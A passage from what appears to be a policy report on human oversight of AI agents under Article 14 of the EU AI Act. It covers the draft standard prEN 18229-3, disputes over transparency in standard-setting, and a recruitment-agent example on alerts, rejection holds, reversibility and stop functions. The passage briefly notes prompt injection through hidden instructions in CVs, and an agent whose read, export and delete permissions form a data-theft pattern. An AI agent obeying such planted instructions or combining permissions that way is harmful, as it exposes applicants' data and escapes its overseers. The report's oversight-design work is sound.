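| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 28 February 2027 | M/613 expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 begins to apply to Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 begins to apply to Annex I systems |

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete the whole route. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission cited it by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists human oversight among the matters it addresses. That could mislead a provider, because the standard concerns the provider's organisation, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it mainly to the quality management duty in Article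 17. A company can have an excellent quality system and still sell an agent that nobody can oversee, so a provider that follows EN 18286 still has to demonstrate compliance with Article 14.

The oversight standard is further behind. The enquiry dates in the table come from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's page for prEN 18229-3. After the enquiry, JTC 21 has to deal with the comments before CEN and CENELEC can adopt the standard and the Commission can assess it.

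EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to citation. If the oversight standard took as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it by the end of August 2027 for the citation to take effect by 2 December. Providers of Annex III agents would still have no time to adapt their products to the cited version, so they will probably have to design from the draft and correct the differences later. The expiry of M/613 in February 2027 is a smaller problem, since the Commission can extend or replace the request, as it did with M/593.

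### Who decides what effective oversight means

Standards experts will make decisions that are not purely technical. If a recruitment agent waits a day before sending rejections, a recruiter has time to correct mistakes, but the employer loses some of the speed it paid for. A software expert can calculate the cost of the delay, but how much delay applicants are entitled to expect is a question about their rights. In her letter, Anjinho observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems. Galvagna (2023) had already argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy for such decisions.

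The Court of Justice has ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards in two cases. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over stone bought by an Irish builder, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law even though private organisations write them. It also held that the Commission must subject these organisations' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations sought access to harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law that applies to them.

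The second ruling matters to anyone affected by an agent, such as a rejected job applicant. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft oversight standard, but once the Commission has cited the finished version, the applicant should be able to request its text under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission maintains that the ruling does not cover drafts, which have no legal effects, or the minutes of the meetings where experts negotiate them. On that reading, the applicant could not use the ruling to find out who argued for a requirement or why.

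Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes and working documents. It also called for a better balance of interests. By the group's own count, reported by Euronews (2025), 55% of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

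The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025. This figure and the campaigners' may both be right, because they use different categories. An "independent" in the questionnaire might be a consultant in the campaigners' count, and the questionnaire's majority includes public authorities, which are not civil society. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the results are on a restricted-access platform whose member list omits professional affiliations.

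The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that companies will be the main users of the standards and have the technical knowledge to write them. It added that AI providers could not take part if JTC 21 applied the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups. These are good reasons to include companies, but not to withhold from the public which companies are represented. On that point, the Commission cited the standards organisations' private status and commercial interests, and said that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect their business model.

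Civil society groups do take part. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups. Equinet, the network of equality bodies, is also involved. The EU pays annual operating grants averaging €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation for all their standardisation work, not just on AI. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process. A small charity may have to choose between sending an expert to meetings and doing its other work, whereas a company that sells agents can treat the expert's time as a business expense.

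The dispute also concerned whether the Commission is responsible for the content of the standards. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was not, although it could decide whether to endorse them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's case law. In its reply to her, the Commission accepted that it has a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that it may not interfere in the technical content if a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. It pointed to its observers, its final assessment and the possibility of formal objections.

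Anjinho then addressed the secrecy of the process in an April letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She noted that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

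The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews their standards meaningfully, and is working to increase civil society participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

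The decision supports the Commission's claim that private experts do not make the final decision, but it concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that the experts' choices are good. The Commission can refuse to cite an oversight standard that does not meet Article 14. But several standards might meet the article while giving applicants different amounts of protection, and on the Commission's own account of its powers, JTC 21 chooses between them. This is the strongest reason to publish the minutes and affiliations. Without them, few people outside the committee can tell whether it chose a short waiting period because longer ones do not improve oversight or because they cost providers more.

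## Choosing oversight measures: review, alerts and continuous monitoring

JTC 21 keeps its discussions confidential, but DIN publishes the contents list of prEN 18229-3 free of charge, and its headings show how the committee has divided up Article 14. DIN charges for the text itself. The British Standards Institution also publishes a scope statement, which adds little except that the draft is mainly for organisations, in any sector, that market AI systems or put them into service. Without the paid text, any account of what a clause requires is an inference from its heading, the Act or related documents.

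Clauses 1 to 4 contain the scope, references, definitions and abbreviations. The requirements are in clauses 5 and 6.

| Clause | Subject | Pages | Part of the Act it probably serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Objectives | 13 | Article 14(1) and (2) |
| 5.2 | Integration with risk management | 13–15 | Article 14(2) and (3) |
| 5.3 | Categories of oversight measure | 15–18 | Article 14(3) |
| 5.4 | Measures that the deployer implements | 19–20 | Article 14(3)(b) |
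| 5.5 | Automation bias and human factors | 21 | Article 14(4)(b) |
| 5.6 | Interpretation of outputs | 21–22 | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| 5.7 | Functions for intervening | 22–23 | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
| 5.8 | Remote biometric identification | 24–26 | Article 14(5) |
| 6 | Documentation | 26–27 | Duties on instructions for use and technical documentation |

The last column is inferred, because the official matching is in Annex ZA, which is part of the paid text. The basic design seems to have survived when the earlier combined draft was split. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary by the German electrical engineering association, listed that draft's topics in February, including risk management, deployer measures, biometric systems and instructions for use. These four reappear as headings.

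No heading in prEN 18229-3 mentions agents, autonomy or runs, though the text may still cover them. Nannini and colleagues, several of whom are active in standards work, argue that any standard implementing Article 14 for systems that take many steps alone must address the resulting gap in oversight. If prEN 18229-3 does so, it is probably in clauses 5.2 to 5.4, which cover how a provider chooses its oversight measures.

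### From a risk scenario to a deadline

Clause 5.2 starts by identifying risk scenarios. The sister draft on logging (iTeh Standards offers a free sample) defines the terms that probably describe these scenarios. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. The logging draft takes these definitions from the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, and the oversight draft probably does the same.

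For the recruitment agent, the hazard might be a ranking model that undervalues foreign degrees. The hazardous situation arises when the day's batch includes an applicant with such a degree, and the harm is that she loses a fair chance of an interview. Under the logging draft's definition, interference with a right counts as harm even if the person is unaware of it. This matters in recruitment because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

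According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft also requires providers to consider a system's autonomy when they identify its risks. The same ranking error is therefore more serious in an agent that sends e-mails than in a program that gives a recruiter a list.

The logging draft hints at how scenarios might lead to specific duties. A provider has to consider whether the harm in any hazardous situation is irreversible. If it is, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The oversight draft may similarly require stricter measures for harm that is irreversible or happens quickly.

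Speed is the subject of clause 5.2.2, on the reaction timeframe, the time within which a person must notice and act to prevent a harm. Call it *R*. An overseer uses up this time in four stages: the warning takes time to appear (*d*), it waits until the overseer gets to it (*w*), the overseer judges it (*j*), and the overseer's command takes effect (*e*). Oversight can prevent the harm only if

*d* + *w* + *j* + *e* ≤ *R*.

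Better alerts and more staff reduce the left side. A provider can also increase *R* by making the agent wait before it acts. Machines often face physical deadlines, but much of an office agent's work is urgent only because somebody designed the agent to act immediately.

Clause 5.2.3 covers the selection and documentation of measures. For the recruitment agent, the result might look like this:

| Risk scenario | When the harm occurs | Possible measure |
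|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects a qualified applicant | When the rejection goes out, or when the interview slots are full | An alert for doubtful rejections |
| The agent e-mails one applicant's data to another | Within seconds | A technical limit on recipients and attachments |
| Hidden instructions in a CV manipulate the agent | Within seconds or minutes | Restricted tools, an alert and a stop function |
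| The agent disadvantages a group of applicants | Gradually, over many runs | A regular review of results by group |

The CV scenario is a well-known weakness of agents. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority has adopted a "rule of 2" for it, based on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison that Meta developed further in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent has all three, since anyone can send it a CV, it holds applicants' personal data and it rejects people. Its provider must either have a person oversee the agent or remove one of the three, most easily by taking away its e-mail account.

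### The three categories of measure

Clause 5.3 has separate headings for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The definitions in this table come from the ordinary meaning of those headings.

| Category | What prompts the person to look | When the person acts | Recruitment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A schedule | After the output and usually after the harm, in time to undo it or prevent the next one | A weekly check of a sample of rejections |
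| Alert-triggered intervention | A warning that a set condition has occurred | Between the warning and the harm, if the reaction timeframe is long enough | A check of one rejection that the system has marked as doubtful |
| Continuous monitoring | Nothing, because the person is already watching | While the harm is developing, perhaps before any warning | Pausing a run when the number of rejections suddenly rises |

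*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a research framework for designing oversight, uses much the same division, classifying interventions as scheduled, conditional or real-time. Judging by the page numbers, the draft devotes about two pages to retrospective review and about one to each of the other two categories.

Older writing on oversight instead describes the human as "in", "on" or "over" the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human prevents accidents; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises attacks; and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback for training. Given these different origins, people now use the term for very different arrangements.

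Baum and Laux (2026) offer a clearer test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is in the loop and works like a gate, as when a system acts only after someone approves. If the process continues but the person could have changed the result, the person is on the loop and works like a switch, as when a system allows ten seconds for a veto and then acts. The screens for these two systems may look almost identical.

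On this test, retrospective review and continuous monitoring put the person on the loop. An alert puts the person in the loop if the agent pauses until someone answers, and on the loop otherwise. Clause 5.3 has no heading for approval before every action. The only heading that clearly describes a mandatory prior check is 5.8.1, on the technical prevention of "unreviewed identification outputs" in biometric systems, where Article 14(5) itself requires confirmation first. This supports Nannini and colleagues' view that the law doesn't generally require prior approval of an agent's actions.

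Baum and Laux argue that human oversight always means being on the loop. They reason that a person who must approve everything is part of the process and may approve without thinking. The warning about thoughtless approval is right, but the definition fits the Act badly. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, and the legislature put this check under the title "Human oversight". Baum and Laux say, however, that they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, and that one person can be both part of the process and an overseer.

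"Over the loop" is the least settled of the three expressions. Some writers use it for a person who decides whether and how to use a system at all, a role others call the human "in command". "On the loop" has no fixed meaning either. Baum and Laux include a person watching a live dashboard, while the Spanish guideline discussed below uses the term only for action after the event. The draft's categories avoid this confusion because they describe what the person does and when.

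### What 500 applications a day require

The following illustrative figures show the workload of each category. The recruitment agent handles 500 applications a day and rejects almost all of them, so this rough calculation counts them all as rejections. If a recruiter needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 25 hours a day. The employer would need more than three full-time recruiters for the checks alone, and would have little reason to keep the agent.

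Suppose 2% of the rejections are wrongful, meaning a competent recruiter would not have made them. An alert catches 80% of these and also flags 5% of the justified rejections.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Justified rejections | 490 | 24.5 | 465.5 |
| All rejections | 500 | 32.5 | 467.5 |

The recruiter receives about 33 alerts and can deal with them in an hour and 40 minutes. About 8 are real, so about three in four are false alarms. Two wrongful rejections that no one has looked at go out each day.

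The provider could make the alert more sensitive. If it caught 95% of wrongful rejections but also flagged 20% of justified ones, each day the recruiter would receive about 108 alerts and spend nearly five and a half hours on them to save one or two more applicants from wrongful rejection. Fewer than one alert in ten would point to a wrongful rejection, and a recruiter who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too. The right setting depends on how the provider weighs an applicant's lost chance against a recruiter's time.

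Retrospective review is a poor way to help individual applicants who were wrongly rejected. A recruiter who checks 50 unflagged rejections a day spends two and a half hours on them and finds about one wrongful rejection every five days. But the employer needs to review a sample of unflagged rejections to learn how good the alert is. The alerts show only how many wrongful rejections were caught, so an alert that misses half of them can look as reliable as one that misses a fifth.

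Continuous monitoring lets a recruiter watch totals, such as the share of applicants rejected or the number of e-mails sent, and stop a run that has plainly gone wrong. The agent may finish the whole batch in minutes, too fast for anyone to judge individual cases. Monitoring would therefore catch an agent that rejects everybody, but not one that wrongly rejects ten people. A sensible provider would combine it with review and alerts.

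### Holding rejections for a day

The calculation assumes that the recruiter gets to an alert before the rejection e-mail goes out. If the agent sends each rejection as soon as it has ranked the applicant, the reaction timeframe is a few seconds. All eight real alerts then arrive too late for the recruiter to stop the e-mails, and the recruiter can only apologise and reopen the applications.

If the provider makes the agent hold every rejection for a day, the reaction timeframe grows from seconds to 24 hours, with no change to the model or the alert. A recruiter who starts promptly can then clear all the alerts in time, because they take about an hour and 40 minutes. One person still couldn't do a full check, which would take 25 hours.

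Baum and Laux call a periodic review that takes place before outputs take effect "synchronous with latency", because they care about whether a person can still intervene in time, however long that takes. A review of a finished batch comes after the ranking but can still prevent the harm. How well a measure protects applicants therefore depends as much on when the agent's outputs take effect as on the measure's category.

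The details of the delay matter:

- A 24-hour hold that begins on Friday evening ends on Saturday, when nobody is at work, so the provider should count in working hours.
- If the agent books interviews at once and holds only the rejections, a rescued applicant may find that no slots are left. It has to hold the bookings too, or keep some slots free.
- The provider must decide what happens if the time runs out and nobody has looked. The agent could release the unflagged rejections automatically but keep each flagged one until a recruiter decides.

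Under that last rule, 33 cases wait for the recruiter's decision, and the other 467 go ahead unless the recruiter intervenes. If the recruiter falls behind, some applicants get late answers, which is a nuisance, but nobody is wrongly rejected beyond the cases the alert missed.

### Many agents and long runs

On an average day, each agent's alerts take an hour and 40 minutes to handle, so one recruiter with no other duties could cover four agents in eight hours. But the four agents probably use the same model, so a faulty update would affect them all at once. If the share of justified rejections flagged rose from 5% to 20%, each agent would produce about 106 alerts. Just when the agents most needed oversight, the recruiter would have 21 hours of work to do in one day.

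The heading of Clause 5.2.5, "Overload and conflict", suggests that the drafters had this problem in mind. "Overload" presumably means more alerts than the overseer can handle. "Conflict" is less clear and might mean two alerts that need attention at once, contradictory instructions from two overseers, or an overseer with other duties. Clause 5.2.6, on the review of oversight assignments, would then be the place to reconsider who oversees what after the workload changes.

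A provider can build in a rule for overload, such as having agents stop taking new applications once 50 alerts are waiting, but it cannot supply the employer with more recruiters. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends that organisations give reviewers sufficient time. Under the Commission's criteria for harmonised standards, prEN 18229-3 can hardly require this. At most, it can require the provider to state how much time it assumed reviewers would have when it designed the system.

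Harm that shows only across a whole run is harder to deal with because more staff may not help. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action can be harmless by itself, but together they form the typical pattern of data theft. He concludes that deployers need a recorded decision to permit, deny or send to a person every consequential action.

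Article 14 does not mention individual actions, and Sirkkavaara promotes his own software for making such decisions, so his reading of the law calls for some caution. His example also shows the limits of judging actions one at a time, since the system can detect the pattern only by comparing each action with earlier ones. In a reply, Remy Wehrung asked why anyone had given the agent all three permissions. It is better to start with that question, because an agent that can't export data doesn't need an export alert.

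Permissions don't help when the harm comes from a pattern of decisions that are each legitimate. Suppose the recruitment agent never invites applicants who have taken a career break. Each rejection looks defensible, so a recruiter who reads them one by one may not notice the pattern. If 50 such applicants apply each day and a fair agent would invite each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, the chance that it invites none in a day is 0.98^50, or about 36%. One day without invitations therefore isn't enough to show a problem. The chance that a fair agent invites none over five days is 0.98^250, or less than 1%, so five days without invitations give the recruiter good reason to investigate.

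By then, a one-day hold has already released the rejections from the first four days. The hold protects applicants against single errors but not against a bias that takes a week to become visible. To address such a bias, the provider needs to test the agent before marketing it, and the employer needs a regular review that compares groups over many runs and a way to reopen old applications. Baum and Laux recommend layers of this kind, in which one person monitors individual decisions and someone more independent examines overall patterns.

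### When nobody can intervene in time

Some agents have to act within seconds. An agent that protects a power grid may need to disconnect a failing component before the fault spreads, and an alert would not give a person time to think. Clause 5.2.4 covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its wording will matter a great deal for agents. Judging by the page numbers of the neighbouring clauses, it is at most about a page long.

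One can read the clause as a reasonable allowance. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver can't correct the braking as it happens, but someone can set its sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand and adjust them based on experience. They call this anticipatory oversight and think it may remain workable for agents that are too fast or too opaque for a person to correct as they act. A rule requiring real-time intervention would forbid such a car to brake by itself and make people less safe. The Act also allows some flexibility, since overseers need their five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

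On this reading, a provider that relies on the clause has to compensate with other safeguards. For example, it might let the grid agent disconnect only certain components, which would be reconnected after ten minutes unless an engineer confirmed the disconnection. Engineers would also review every disconnection afterwards.

The other reading is that the clause lets providers avoid effective oversight. Whether a person can intervene in time often depends on how the provider built the agent. A recruitment agent that sends rejections instantly leaves no time for intervention, so its provider could declare and document that intervention is infeasible, even though its own design caused the problem. The legal objection, as stated in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for ineffective oversight, is that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system,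 not just one who is present. The words "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) concern whether the provider builds a measure into the system, and they do not release anyone from effective oversight.

The heading slightly favours the first reading. "Technical" suggests that cost and convenience don't count, and "real-time" suggests that other forms of intervention remain necessary. The clause also comes under risk management, where a provider must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the heading doesn't settle whether the provider must judge feasibility for the product as built or for the task it performs, which is the decisive point.

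Only the second approach is defensible. The provider should ask whether the action would still serve its purpose if it came later. A rejection e-mail would, as would most refunds, bookings and software updates, but an emergency disconnection would not. The answer may also differ between actions by the same agent. The grid agent can disconnect a component at once and still wait for approval before it installs a patch. If the final text lets a provider rely on a delay it chose not to build in, the Commission would have good reason to refuse to cite that clause.

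### Measures left to the deployer

Article 14(3) allows a provider to leave some measures to the deployer. The three parts of clause 5.4 cover the conditions for doing so and the documentation, "limitations on residual risk" (the risk that remains after all the measures have taken effect), and specifications for notifications that the deployer implements.

The heading on limitations could mean that a provider may leave only small risks to deployers, or that the deployer's measures must bring the total risk down to an acceptable level. The second reading would match the risk management draft, which, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), contains methods for deciding whether a set of measures achieves such a level. Under either reading, a provider should not be able to sell a dangerous agent and simply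 instruct the deployer to watch it carefully.

The recruitment figures show why a limit is necessary. When a recruiter handles every alert, two wrongful rejections a day remain. If short staffing means the recruiter handles only half the alerts, about four that correctly flag a wrongful rejection go unread. If the agent sends those rejections anyway, six applicants a day are wrongly rejected instead of two, so the residual risk triples although the software is the same. A provider that relies on the recruiter therefore has to tell the employer how many alerts to expect and how long each takes to handle, and should test what happens when nobody responds.

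The provider can reasonably leave notifications to the deployer, because the employer knows whether its recruiters read e-mail, use a chat program or work from a task list. The provider can still specify what an alert must contain, how quickly it must arrive and who receives it next if the first person doesn't react. An alert that arrives an hour late does little harm if the agent holds rejections for a day, but if the agent acts within minutes, the provider would do better to build the alert in.

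### The Spanish guideline

The most detailed official advice currently comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. It developed its guideline on human oversight with companies and experts in a pilot programme for the AI Act and revised it in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The guideline is not binding, and AESIA presents it as a stopgap until the harmonised standards arrive.

AESIA distinguishes three levels of human oversight. A human in command bears ultimate responsibility and makes the critical decisions. A human in the loop intervenes before each action. A human on the loop can reverse an action after the system has carried it out. AESIA wants a human in command in every case. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop as well, even if the volume of actions is high. It advises against relying on later reversal because the effects on people's fundamental rights may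 be difficult to undo.

Its two main examples suit that advice because both systems only make proposals and neither has to act quickly. A doctor validates each dose that a smart insulin pump proposes before the patient refills the pump, and a public official decides on each family's application for aid after seeing the system's proposal. The advice would be much harder to apply to a pump that adjusted the dose by itself every few minutes.

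For the recruitment agent, following AESIA's recommendation would again require 25 hours of checking a day. AESIA's reasoning is sound, but a one-day hold would address much of the same concern with a fraction of the effort, because the recruiter could stop a doubtful rejection before it affects anyone. The Spanish scheme doesn't include this option, since it recognises only approval before an action and reversal afterwards. The draft standard's categories seem better suited to agents in this respect, if the final text ties them to the reaction timeframe. AESIA's approach would still be right where errors are grave and irreversible and there are few decisions to check.

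AESIA also leaves the choice of level to the deployer, while the provider supplies the technical means for each. This gives employers flexibility, but it fits poorly with Article 14(3), which requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before placing the system on the market. An employer that switched the recruitment agent from approval to later reversal might be using it in a way the provider never assessed.

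The AESIA guideline also says that, whatever the level, the system needs a way to be deactivated immediately, and its records should show both what it proposed or did and what the person finally decided. AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment to see whether overseers notice them. For example, a recruiter might receive a batch in which the agent has rejected several obviously qualified applicants.

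The guideline ends with a list of 32 items that providers and deployers can document. Of these, 24 concern the Act's other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity, or the interfaces for monitoring them. The remaining eight cover governance, the forced-error mode, the level of autonomy and the means of interruption. The list includes neither a reaction timeframe nor an expected number of alerts, so a provider could complete it without working out whether its overseer has time to act.

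## Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping an agent's actions

An overseer who spots a mistake in time still needs a control to correct it. Points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) list these controls, and clause 5.7 of prEN 18229-3 has headings for four of them: "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". The clause takes up at most two pages according to DIN's contents list, so it can hardly go into much detail about particular kinds of system.

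The definitions in the table follow from the Act's wording and the ordinary meaning of the terms. The example is a program that only scores CVs.

| Function | Article 14(4) | What the overseer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | (d) | Leaves an output without effect and puts nothing in its place | Ignores the score and reads the CV |
| Override | (d) | Replaces the system's decision before it takes effect | Moves a low-scoring applicant to the shortlist |
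| Reverse | (d) | Undoes an effect that the output has already had | Reopens an application that the employer closed because of the score |
| Safe state transition | (e) | Halts the system in a condition in which it causes no further harm | Switches the scoring off |

Stopping an agent affects the running system, while disregarding, overriding or reversing affects a particular output. A recruiter can reverse one rejection while the agent carries on, or stop the agent without undoing anything it has done. AESIA treats point (e), on stopping, as a further specification of point (d), on the other three functions. It recommends the same measure for both, a choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. That choice is not specific enough for an agent, because deciding who approves its actions doesn't determine whether a stop command also cancels e-mails waiting in a queue.

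The Act also mentions two abilities that have no separate heading in the standard. Under point (d), the overseer can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and under point (e), they can intervene in its operation without halting it. For example, a recruiter might take one applicant out of the batch and handle the case by hand, or block the agent's e-mail account while it goes on ranking. Clause 5.7.1, "General", may cover both abilities. Even if it doesn't, providers have to make them possible because the Act requires them.

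### When the output is already an act

Disregarding and overriding suit a system that gives advice. If a system scores job applicants, a bad score has no effect until the recruiter acts on it. The provider needs to build very little to let the recruiter ignore the score.

The recruitment agent may send a rejection a fraction of a second after deciding on it. By the time the recruiter sees the output, it is already in the applicant's inbox. The recruiter can no longer disregard it, and can override it only by sending a second message that contradicts the first. The recruiter therefore has to rely on reversal, which is the hardest of the three functions to guarantee.

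Point (d) requires that the overseer be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output "in any particular situation". The better reading is that at least one of these functions has to work for every output that matters, although a provider could argue from the word "or" that offering any one of them is enough. An agent that can correct its database but can't recall an e-mail meets this requirement only for the database. For the e-mail, its provider has to let the recruiter intervene before it is sent, unless the risk is so small that this would be disproportionate.

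If reviewing an agent's actions afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk, Nannini and colleagues want the provider to supply confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where feasible, and automation limits that the deployer can adjust.

### Which actions can be undone

Providers therefore need to know which of an agent's actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act. The examples in the last column are this report's own and apply the paper's criteria to an office agent.

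| Class | Criterion | Suggested rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Reading a CV |
| Restorable | The earlier state can return exactly | Act, then notify | A private draft; an internal calendar entry; a database change with a backup |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | A payment with an agreed refund procedure |
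| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | A payment that only the recipient can return |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act autonomously | A rejection e-mail; a disclosure of personal data |

An agent's action can be undone exactly only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or organisation the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The calendar entry meets all three conditions until the invitation reaches the applicant, who may then book a day off work. A disclosure of personal data fails the last condition immediately, so restoring a backup cannot undo it.

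The rejection e-mail is harder to classify than the table suggests. The message is irreversible under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria because the applicant cannot unread it, but the employer can reopen the application as long as interview slots remain. If "output" in point (d) means the decision rather than the message, a rejection is partly reversible for a few days, although the applicant may have accepted another job in the meantime.

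Applying the classes strictly would require a person to approve every rejection, which would take the recruiter 25 hours a day. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of how serious the harm would be. A provider has to consider both reversibility and severity, and can reasonably treat a rejection that the employer can reopen the next day differently from an e-mail that reveals an applicant's illness.

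Even a restorable action can become hard to undo if other people keep working. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then changed it, and the researchers tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so the undo would have appeared successful if someone had only compared the two states.

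An employer would make the same mistake if it restored last night's backup of the applicant database to remove a faulty ranking, because it would also lose this morning's applications and any notes recruiters had since added to the files.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use through a common connection protocol, MCP. Of the 203 that change something, they provisionally labelled 115 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of the tools with the help of AI suggestions. His 148 ratings matched the original labels only about half the time, and where they differed, his were nearly always stricter. A review by one co-author can't show which labels are right, but it suggests that two assessors could easily classify the same action differently, which is a problem for a standard whose tests have to be reproducible. JTC 21 could reduce such disagreement by specifying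 which effects count, above all whether notifying an outsider makes an otherwise restorable change irreversible.

### Creating a chance to intervene

Providers can also make fewer of an agent's actions irreversible, for example by staging them, which means holding each action as a proposal before it takes effect. The recruitment agent writes its rejections to an outbox it can't send from, and a separate program sends them later. Until then, the recruiter can disregard a rejection by deleting it or override it by replacing it with an invitation. The one-day hold is a form of staging in which unflagged rejections go out by default.

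For changes inside the employer's own systems, the provider can use transactions. A transaction is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail, so an agent can't close an application and then crash before recording why. But rollback, the command that cancels a transaction, only works while the transaction is open. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a database tool completed each update before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

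Long runs therefore need compensating actions, steps that make up for earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes two systems that use them. SagaLLM plans compensating actions along with the workflow and carries them out in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, which a separate undo agent can work back through. The recruitment agent might compensate by withdrawing a booking, reopening the application and writing to the applicant. Such compensation leaves traces, because the applicant would then have received two contradictory e-mails.

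An undo also has to deal with what the agent remembers. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which can only partly be restored. Resetting one without the other is dangerous. If the provider resets only the agent's context to a point before it sent the rejections, the agent may send them all again. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores context and environment together and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use when it continues. The agent also needs a permanent list of the e-mails it has sent, because no system can take them back.

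Limits on permissions, such as read-only access, remove the dangerous action. Nannini and colleagues also recommend issuing credentials just in time, so that the agent receives access only for the action it is about to perform. This also helps stop an agent, because the service that issues the credentials can refuse the next credential.

Finally, the provider can require approval only for irreversible steps. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, leans towards this approach in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The law firm Freshfields reports in *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* that the authority wants particular attention paid to irreversible actions such as deleting data or sending communications. Another firm's summary, Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, adds that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reversible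 its actions need to be.

Requiring approval for only some actions may save less effort than expected. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded runs of an agent, some of which contained attacks. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their own rule, which sorts actions by reversibility, would have led to 1,904 approval requests, or about one for every five actions. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have led to 1,895, so sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of requests.

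The classification changed where the agent had to ask. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions, and the cruder rule only 18. The whole difference arose because their rule treated web pages the agent opened as a possible way for data to leak. Nobody approved or refused any actions in this study, so it can't show how many attacks a tired recruiter would have approved.

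Nannini and colleagues propose that when an action is awaiting approval, the system trace which planned actions depend on it and suspend only those. While the recruiter considers one doubtful rejection, for example, the agent can continue with the other applicants, except those competing for the same interview slot. They also propose that the system recheck the suspended actions before resuming them, because the situation may have changed.

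### A safe state after 200 rejections

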